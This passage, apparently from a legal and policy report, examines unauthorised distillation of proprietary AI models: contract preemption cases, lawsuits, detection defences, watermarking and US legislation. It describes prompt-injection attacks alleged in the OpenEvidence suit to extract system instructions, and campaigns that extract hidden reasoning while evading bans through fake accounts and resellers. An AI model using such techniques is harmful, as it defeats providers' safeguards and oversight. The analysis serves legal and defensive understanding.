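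A third reply is that a competing-model clause restricts a purpose, not copying itself. OpenAI's customers may print, sell and translate the outputs as long as they do not use them to develop a competing model. Henderson and Lemley accept a similar argument for some "responsible use" rules, such as a ban on running a disinformation campaign with ChatGPT. They think courts would more readily see these rules as protecting the public, and that narrow ones could be enforceable. They reject the argument for bans on competition, which they see as an attempt to create a private copyright. This distinction rests more on policy than on the extra-element test, and a judge who applied the test literally could treat both kinds of purpose alike. A distiller would answer that training involves copying the text, so a ban on training is in practice a ban on copying.

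Lawyers have also criticised Alsup's reasoning. A commentary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, questions how copyright law can preempt claims over user names and likes, which it doesn't cover. Guy Rub, a law professor, defends the decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. He notes that conflict preemption let Alsup avoid a series of Ninth Circuit cases in which judges had refused to apply Section 301 to contract claims.

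Those cases matter because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California and their standard US terms choose its law. In a 2017 survey, Rub counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts that follow *ProCD*, though Henderson and Lemley think it may be moving away from that position. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, so a provider suing in California today would have a reasonable chance of defeating a preemption defense.

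### Reddit's lawsuits

Later rulings have not settled the question. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for collecting its users' posts to train Claude, making five claims under California law, including breach of contract. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to the state court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she found none of the claims equivalent to copyright, because they concerned how Anthropic gained access, strain on Reddit's servers, promises to users about privacy, and false statements by Anthropic.

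The ruling helps providers, but it decided only which court would hear the case. Anthropic had to show that the case belonged in federal court, and judges resolve any doubt on that question against the party that moved the case there. Thompson wrote that the two companies "are contractually bound", but she was relying on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the claims on the ground that copyright law preempts them. The two sides argued before Judge Harold Kahn for nearly two hours on August 12 (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reports that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule. No decision had been publicly reported by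 early December 2026.

Even if Reddit wins on privacy, a provider suing over distillation probably could not make the same argument, because it would be protecting its business rather than its users' posts. Anthropic's defense against Reddit is also the one a distiller would use against Anthropic. If that defense defeats Reddit's contract claim, it will weaken the ban in Anthropic's own terms.

Reddit also sued SerpApi, a company that collects search results, and the AI search company Perplexity in New York. *Judge: Perplexity, SerpApi Must Face Reddit's AI Scraping Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge there had dismissed Reddit's claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment as preempted. Thompson had let the same two claims stand in Reddit's case against Anthropic.

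| Case | Court | Material | Did copyright law override the state-law claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, 1996 | Federal appeals court, Chicago | Telephone listings | No |
| *ML Genius v. Google*, 2022 | Federal appeals court, New York | Song lyrics | Yes |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, 2024 | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Public posts | Yes, for collecting and selling the posts |
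| *Reddit v. Anthropic*, 2026 | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Posts and comments | No, but the ruling decided only which court would hear the case |
| Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, 2026 | Federal trial court, New York | Posts and comments | Yes, for unfair competition and unjust enrichment |

### Proving the breach and getting a remedy

A provider's logs record what a customer asked and received, but not what the customer did with the text. The provider could infer that the customer had trained a model on it from the pattern of requests or from similarities between the customer's model and its own. If those facts made its claim plausible, the provider could use the lawsuit to demand the customer's training records, which would be much better evidence. The records described in the last section would therefore help show whether the customer had followed the terms.

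The provider would also need to show that the breach caused it a loss. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge Alsup noted that California law allows no claim for a breach that causes no damage, and that X had not alleged any harm from the way Bright Data gained access (MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*). A distiller usually pays for every answer, so the provider would have to prove that it lost sales to the new chatbot and separate those from sales it lost to other competitors. For a university model that nobody sells, the loss may be close to zero.

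An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, might be worth more to the provider than damages. Courts usually grant one only when money would not repair the harm, so the difficulty of measuring the loss would help the provider here. A judge could readily order the company to stop collecting answers. Ordering it to withdraw or delete the chatbot is a much bigger step, and without a copyright claim the provider could not use the part of the Copyright Act that provides for destruction. A judge would also consider how much of the model came from the provider's text. Restricted transcription tools produced 0.35% of Agaram's training data, and an order to delete a model over so small a share would be hard to justify. If the developer has published the weights, deleting its own copy changes little.

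Many of the companies that US providers accuse of distilling their models are in China, so a provider first has to persuade a US court that it has jurisdiction over them. Disney and other studios sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, for copyright infringement over its video generator. In 2026 the court rejected MiniMax's argument that US courts had no jurisdiction over it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. MiniMax* (2026). A provider might make an argument similar to the studios' against a foreign distiller. Collecting any money the court awarded would be a separate problem if the company kept its assets in China.

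### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

US law protects information as a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* concludes that weights and training methods easily meet this definition. A claim against a distiller is difficult, however, because the distiller sees only the model's answers, which the provider sells to anyone with an account.

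A provider could argue that the answers, taken together, reveal something secret about how the model works. But US trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works. It is unclear whether training on outputs counts as reverse engineering, and courts are split on whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering. Henderson and Lemley think a standard online contract should not be able to forbid what trade secret law deliberately allows.

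In the European Union, the Trade Secrets Directive also allows reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products, unless a contract restricts it. That exception may give a provider's terms more weight in Europe, but only if there is a secret to protect. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, doubts that outputs available to thousands of users could be secret or confidential, and sees no obvious reason to treat questioning a public AI service differently from testing any other product. Jenkins also considers patents a poor fit. Google and others hold patents on distillation, but Anthropic does not. A patent owner would also have to show that the rival used the patented process or design, not just that its model behaves similarly.

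### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

No lawsuit by a model provider over distillation was publicly known by early December 2026, though a provider may have filed one quietly or settled a dispute in private. The closest cases come from OpenEvidence, a company that answers doctors' questions with AI.

On February 26, 2025, OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts for theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection, breach of contract and unfair competition. It alleged that Pathway had entered its platform with stolen credentials and used dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions, to extract the system's controlling instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) adds that Pathway had allegedly posed as a medical provider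 in Pensacola, Florida, because the service was open only to professionals.

Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) predicted that the case would test whether developers may lawfully learn from a rival model's outputs. Pathway argued in June that prompting a public service is lawful reverse engineering and that instructions anyone could obtain by asking were not secret. In August, OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims but kept its contract claim, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction*. So the court never decided whether prompt injection is an improper way to obtain a secret.

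OpenEvidence withdrew its whole suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was suing separately, bought Pathway. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). It settled a third case, against Veracity Health, shortly afterwards. Even a ruling in these cases would have been an imperfect guide to how courts would treat distillation, since Pathway allegedly took the product's hidden instructions rather than a large set of ordinary answers.

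Providers have reasons not to be the first to test these bans in court. A loss would show every customer that the clause is unenforceable, while an untested clause still deters cautious companies. Suspending an account costs almost nothing. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies defending their own use of web data benefit when courts refuse to enforce website terms. Anthropic wrote to federal officials to complain about Alibaba, according to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work*.

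### Computer-access law and false accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. For years, some courts applied it to anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that a person who is entitled to access information does not violate the Act by misusing it. By the same reasoning, a customer who has a valid account with an AI service and trains a model on its answers has probably not violated the Act.

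A provider would have a good argument that a company broke the law if it had banned the company and the company came back under another name, and a better one if the company used stolen credentials. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures, a start-up that displayed users' Facebook data, had broken the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. A hosted model behind a login is more like Facebook than like a public website.

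Using false accounts may also be fraud, which requires a deliberate lie that caused a loss to someone who relied on it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Copyright law is less likely to preempt a fraud claim because it does not deal with deception, and Thompson cited false statements as one reason for letting Reddit's claims stand. Anthropic would still have to show a loss, which would be easy for accounts that used stolen payment cards or abused free trials, and harder for accounts whose users paid full price.

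Two other claims look weaker. US law forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and Reddit's claim of this kind survived in New York because its users' posts are copyrighted. A lock on a model's uncopyrighted answers probably does not qualify. In California, a claim for interfering with a provider's servers requires harm to the servers. X could bring such a claim against Bright Data only after it amended its complaint in 2024 to allege server failures, and a distiller who stays within the API's limits would not cause any.

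### Competition law as a limit on the clause

A company may generally refuse to sell to a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it sells on the condition that the buyer does not compete. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit alleging that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that signed agreements not to compete with it. Henderson and Lemley expect judges to be similarly wary of competing-model clauses, particularly because the clauses have no time or geographic limits. They also cite a California statute that voids agreements not to compete.

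This defence is uncertain because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that restraints between businesses, unlike those on employees, are void only if they harm competition on balance. A provider would argue that its customers can still compete using their own data or an open-weight teacher model, and that many companies sell similar models. OpenAI's clause is easier to defend this way than Anthropic's broader ban on building competing products.

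European law offers customers further arguments, which Jenkins treats as open questions. Consumers can challenge unfair standard terms, but businesses that buy API access generally cannot use the same rules. The Digital Markets Act requires large platforms designated by the European Commission to let other companies' products work with theirs.

### Three different defendants

A company that buys a million answers in its own name has accepted the terms and left a complete record of its requests. Its best defence is preemption, which is stronger in New York than in a court that follows *ProCD*. If it loses, it will probably have to compensate the provider for any lost sales the provider can prove, and it may have to stop selling a chatbot trained on the answers. The provider will also suspend its account, possibly long before any court rules. The suspension may do more harm than the lawsuit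 to a start-up whose product depends on that account.

Providers have their strongest legal claims against a developer that uses thousands of fake accounts, because it has fewer defences. It is bound by the terms even if it accepted them under a false name, and it faces claims for fraud, and perhaps for unauthorised access, that do not depend on the competing-model clause. But it is also the hardest defendant to identify and may be beyond the practical reach of a US court, so providers are least likely to collect damages from it.

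Someone who downloads a published dataset of a model's answers has usually not agreed to the provider's terms, copied anything the provider owns or accessed its systems. The provider could sue the customer who published the answers if its terms forbade publication. To pursue the downloader, it would have to show that they played a part in the breach, for example by paying the customer to collect the answers. An ordinary downloader faces more legal risk from the dataset's own licence, or from people whose private messages are in it, than from the provider.

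## How providers detect and block distillation

Providers have rarely needed a court to act against customers they suspect of distillation. As their terms allow, they decide who may open an account, monitor traffic for signs of bulk collection, close accounts, and hide the part of a model's work that is most useful for training. Because the provider makes these decisions itself, a wrongly accused customer has to convince the provider of the mistake.

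### The campaigns that providers reported

In its complaint of February 2026, Anthropic divided the 16 million exchanges among the three companies it held responsible.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other models' answers | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
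| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, images | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

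The accusations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic described Alibaba's activity between April 22 and June 5 as the largest known attack of this kind (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In its September misuse report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of such attacks and alleged that some had relayed their own customers' conversations to Claude. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone from May to July, peaking at almost 3 million a day (Cornelißen 2026, *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures cannot be added.

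A single training example can span many exchanges. If each of the 151 million exchanges were one step by an agent, and a trajectory took 35 steps as in SWE-smith, they would make about 4.3 million trajectories. Shen and colleagues needed only 16,000 trajectories to bring a student model close to its teacher on a coding test.

OpenAI and Google made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported another attempt, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or reached stored conversations.

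The providers made all of these attributions themselves, using logs that outsiders cannot inspect, and they compete with the companies they accuse. The US advisory mentioned earlier, which Beijing rejected, came from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and it dates DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024 (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). The advisory gives the accusations some support, but it is unclear how much of the agencies' evidence came from the providers. The accused companies do not appear to have published detailed replies.

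### Restricting and closing accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Distillers can get around such limits by buying access from resellers, who run large networks of accounts and mix the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. One such network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic responded with stricter identity checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which these networks abused most often.

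Limits on individual accounts do not help much when the traffic is spread over many accounts. In the February figures, 24,000 accounts generated sixteen million exchanges, or roughly 700 each, which an honest developer could easily exceed in an afternoon of automated testing.

Banning accounts works only if it is fast. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. By October, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data (许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

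Bans also cost the provider money, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. The amount is hard to estimate, since a trillion tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices would bring in $200,000 if they were all cached input and $40 million if they were all output.

When one company bans a distiller, the distiller can move to another, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation (Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to raise awareness of adversarial distillation without discouraging legitimate uses (*Adversarial Distillation*).

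### Recognising bulk collection

Most requests in a distillation campaign look harmless individually. For example, a prompt asking for careful data analysis could come from any business. Anthropic therefore looks for thousands of variations of the same prompt that target skills valuable for training and come from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods or send requests in sync.

OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to detect distillation. According to Semafor, they look for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

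Two of those signs also appear in ordinary work. A company that compares two versions of its customer-service bot scores many answers, and a team that builds a permitted spam classifier generates synthetic data in bulk. Banerjee and colleagues' experiment on preference data involved almost 3.4 million automated judgments and would have looked very suspicious if run on a proprietary model.

Distillation is also common. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes learning from proprietary models as a standard technique in a long-standing grey area. Its author helped build the Olmo models, which learned from both open and proprietary teacher models. Providers therefore have to choose which distillers to pursue, and they can't do that from traffic patterns alone.

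### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the most valuable data a distiller can collect. 许 reports that in a test by Anthropic, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of those traces solved 71.8%. Students trained on exact traces also did better in a similar comparison by OpenAI on coding and defensive security tasks (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

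Customers of Claude's reasoning models usually receive a summary of the model's reasoning. The API also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software cannot read but sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier work.

Since August 31, 2026, new API accounts using certain models have faced a further check. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each block of encrypted reasoning is tied to the exact conversation before it, including the system instructions and the list of tools. If the customer changes any of that, Claude can no longer use the block. OpenAI's API has a similar rule and drops the reasoning that follows an edited message. Its classifiers also check the text that a model passes to outside tools for hidden reasoning.

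The rule forces some honest developers to rewrite their software. Anthropic says on its help page that it expects the most common problem to be programs that shorten long conversations on the customer's side, and it offers a replacement that does this on Anthropic's servers.

### Anthropic's October results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. The methods combine the conversation check, classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying.

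The figure counts only reasoning tokens, which fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of their earlier number, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Ordinary answers, code and summaries can still serve as training data, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices.

Since September 24, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If one attempt in 100 gets through, a distiller charged for blocked requests pays for 100 requests per trace, instead of the one it would pay for if blocked requests were free.

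O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Those tests cover attacks that OpenAI already knew how to simulate, and real distillers will look for others.

### What a 0.1% error rate means

Anthropic's classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is a share of legitimate requests, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000. A customer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to ten blocked, and a service that handles 100 million a day could wrongly block up to 100,000.

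Agents are more exposed because one task takes many requests. If the errors were independent, an agent that made 35 calls would have a 3.4% chance of hitting at least one wrongful block:

1 − 0.999³⁵ ≈ 0.034

Also, even with a low error rate, most flagged requests may be legitimate if extraction attempts are rare. The table assumes 10 million requests, a classifier that catches 90% of extraction attempts (an invented figure) and a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%.

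| Share of requests that are extraction attempts | Attempts caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

Blocking a request because of a single flag does little harm, and being charged for wrongly blocked requests would add about 0.1% to an honest customer's bill. Closing an account because of a single flag would be reckless, so a provider needs to look for a pattern of flags. Even a pattern can mislead, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer whose normal work resembles extraction will trigger the classifier repeatedly, while most customers never will.

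One unconfirmed public complaint describes that kind of mistake. On November 24, 2026, an anonymous writer on Hacker News claimed that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The writer said that the company trains no models and suspected that the accusation came from its automated tests, which run whenever it changes its AI settings. Cornelißen notes that the writer did not publish Anthropic's message and that Anthropic had not commented by November 26. Other users suggested that someone had stolen the company's API key. A stolen key would also cause trouble for an honest customer, because Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

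It is hard for a company to prove it has not trained a model. Cornelißen recommends using separate keys for production and testing, and logging which process sent each request.

### Testing a finished model for its teacher's traces

After a rival releases a model, a provider may want to know whether the model learned from the provider's outputs. The simplest clue is a chatbot that names the wrong company as its maker. This is weak evidence, because the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers and any model trained on web text will have learned from some of them.

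A likelihood-ratio test compares the suspect with models whose history the tester knows. The tester trains a set of small "shadow" models, half of them on the provider's outputs and half without, and then measures how well each one predicts those outputs. Suppose the prediction error, where lower is better, averages 0.90 in the first half and 1.10 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. A suspect with an error of 0.95 lies one standard deviation from the first average and three from the second. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ratio is

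Λ = exp((3² − 1²) / 2) = e⁴ ≈ 55

The suspect model's score is therefore 55 times as likely if the model trained on the outputs as if it did not. The probability that it trained on them also depends on how common such training is, and falls from about 98% if half of comparable models had done so to about 36% if only one in 100 had.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for whether a model had trained on a particular example. At low false-positive rates, it was ten times as powerful as earlier methods. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that such tests barely beat random guessing on language models in most settings, partly because a large model is trained on each text only a few times.

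The shadow models also have to resemble the suspect, and the provider usually does not know which base model or other data the rival used. Cost is less of an obstacle when the student is small. At Shen and colleagues' prices, training Qwen 3-32B on 16,000 trajectories costs about $900, so 64 shadow models would cost around $57,000. Nobody could train that many shadow models to match one that a rival had trained from scratch at full scale.

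Dataset inference gets around the weakness of single examples by pooling many of them. If each example shifts the measured signal by d standard deviations, n independent examples together shift their average by

z = d × √n

Dataset inference tests whether a model derives from a dataset by combining weak evidence from many examples. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations is undetectable in one example or even 100 (z = 0.5), but with 10,000 examples z reaches 5, which chance would almost never produce. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the method and could show with more than 99% confidence that an image classifier derived from its owner's data, while revealing only 50 of the classifier's training examples. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. It correctly identified which parts of a large public text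 collection the models had trained on, with no false positives, although at a fairly lenient threshold of p < 0.1.

The method needs similar text for comparison that the suspect model cannot have seen. A provider can produce this by having the same teacher answer the same prompts again and keeping the new answers private. If the suspect predicts the answers the provider sold noticeably better than the new ones, it probably trained on the sold answers. But the provider needs a copy of what it sold, which it doesn't have for customers with zero data retention. It also needs the suspect's token probabilities, which are available for an open-weight model but usually not for a hosted one.

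### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can also mark its text in advance. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret key and the preceding token split the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and a "red" part before each new token. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count them. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of T tokens contains g green ones, then

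z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and 52% of the student's tokens are green, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives z = 1.3. A score at least that high occurs by chance about one time in ten. A sample of 10,000 tokens gives z = 4, which is reached by chance about once in 30,000 times.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. When they could examine the student's weights, they detected watermarked training data with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Unlike the shadow-model test, this method doesn't require guessing how the rival built its model.

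The provider has to add the watermark when it generates the text, so watermarking cannot help with data that distillers have already collected. Rewriting the text or mixing it with more unmarked data weakens the signal. Short answers have little room for a watermark, so a model trained on 50,000 one-word spam labels would carry almost no trace of it.

A watermark also shows where text came from, but not who broke a contract. A model trained on a public dataset of a provider's answers would test positive for the watermark even if its developer had never accepted the provider's terms. Giving each customer a separate key would solve this, because the watermark would then identify the account that bought the text.

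### Outputs altered to resist distillation

Some researchers want to alter a model's text so that other models learn less from it. In antidistillation sampling, the provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the distiller's student and estimates how much each possible next token would damage that student's training. It adds this estimate, multiplied by a strength λ, to the usual scores of its own model, the teacher, and then samples a token. The teacher still tends to reach the right answer, but its reasoning is harder to learn from. Raising λ hurts the student more but eventually makes the teacher less accurate too. Honest customers also receive the same altered text as distillers.

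Anthropic said in February that it was developing model safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without degrading them for legitimate customers. The companies named in the US advisory had apparently expected such measures, since the agencies found that the companies checked whether providers had altered their models' behaviour.

### What counts as beating a defence

Semafor reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considers distillation a technical problem, whereas Uren doubts that America can beat it. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that detection had met with mixed success and that stricter controls make the services harder to use. They disagree partly because they judge the problem by different standards.

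Anthropic and OpenAI mostly measure how much hidden reasoning leaks, and by that measure the new defences are close to complete. But a distiller cares about how well the student performs, and in Anthropic's own test the student trained on summaries still solved 71.8% of the coding problems. How much of the teacher's benefit the summaries withheld depends on the student's score without any help from Claude, which is not given. The summaries withheld 83% of the benefit if that score was 70%, but only 21% if it was 40%.

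People can also disagree about what counts as extraction. Anthropic's complaint about DeepSeek included prompts that asked Claude to explain, step by step, how it might have reached a finished answer. These prompts produce a new explanation rather than a copy of the hidden trace. Teachers and auditors often ask for the same thing. OpenAI stresses protecting exact traces, so a distiller who collected good explanations of this kind might be seen as breaking Anthropic's defences but not OpenAI's.

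### The cost to honest researchers

O'Shei objects that customers cannot read the reasoning they pay for. They need it, O'Shei argues, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and someone who sees only a summary may notice too late to stop the agent.

Researchers who study how models reason lose more, because a summary cannot show whether a model considered cheating and decided against it, or whether its stated reasons match the steps it took. These researchers often change one earlier message to see how the later reasoning shifts. The conversation check makes this harder on Claude because an edit invalidates the reasoning after it. Open-weight models have no such restriction, so much of this research can only be done properly on them, and its findings may not hold for the proprietary models that most people use.

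## Government action against unauthorised distillation

A provider can close a distiller's account, but only a government can cut off the distiller's supply of chips or freeze its assets. In 2026 US developers pressed the US government to treat unauthorised distillation as theft of national technology, not just a breach of contract. By early December the White House had publicly accused a Chinese company of doing this, and members of Congress had proposed at least four bills, none of which appears to have become law.

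### From breach of terms to security threat

OpenAI took its February 2026 complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). On its face, the complaint was about a customer breaking a seller's rules. Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) lists the commercial and safety concerns that providers cite for their bans, and adds that foreign militaries and intelligence services might use the resulting models.

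Export policy was another reason for government action. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that Chinese companies get around those limits by distilling American models instead of training their own.

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). Just Security reports that the next day the State Department told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

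The memorandum promised to share information with companies, develop defensive practices and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. It also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from IAPS, a think tank that favours stronger action, objects that the memorandum named no legal power for punishing anyone and did not address the chips that distillers need for training, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

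### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of training on Nvidia GB300 servers that were newly acquired or accessed through Thailand.

Kratsios objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", but called making "smaller, more efficient models" vital to open innovation. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the government knew that K3 had learned from Fable, and that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment before publication. Anthropic's September allegation that Moonshot had relayed customers'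 requests to Claude fits the accusation, but it does not show how much K3 gained.

### The November report

On April 29, the House Homeland Security and China committees opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings.

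The committees' report of November 20 concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. This is a strong claim, because providers' logs do not show how much of a finished model's ability came from the providers' answers. The committees also found that American companies were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee make two sets of recommendations that bear on distillation, headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The second takes up about one of the roughly twelve pages of recommendations. Others concern building American alternatives and tracking which models companies run. In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion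 to remove, and warn that a model people have downloaded, adapted and renamed would be harder to trace.

### H.R. 8283

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. It would apply to "closed-source" models owned by Americans, and it calls the forbidden conduct a "model extraction attack". This means the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

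- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that "specifically prohibit the use of model outputs or interactions" to develop another model

Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and timing, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the provider's terms, or that the provider has authorised, is not an attack.

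The penalties would apply only to foreign persons and companies. The government would have 180 days to identify those that carried out attacks, and foreign resellers that knowingly helped customers evade location restrictions. It would publish the attackers' names. Officials from several departments would then vote on adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. Exporters generally need a licence, which is hard to get, to send controlled American goods or technology to a listed company.

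The President could also freeze an attacker's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Anyone who broke those sanctions, such as an American start-up that kept paying a blocked company for its API, would face IEEPA's usual civil fine, which is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The bill does not make distillation itself a crime or give providers a new right to sue.

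In the version of the bill introduced on April 15, the Entity List vote covers only companies identified through follow-up monitoring of attacks that occur after the first assessment. Yet the vote is due 210 days after the bill becomes law, just 30 days after the deadline for that assessment. Under a literal reading, the campaigns that providers reported in 2026 would not lead to a vote, although the President could still impose sanctions for them.

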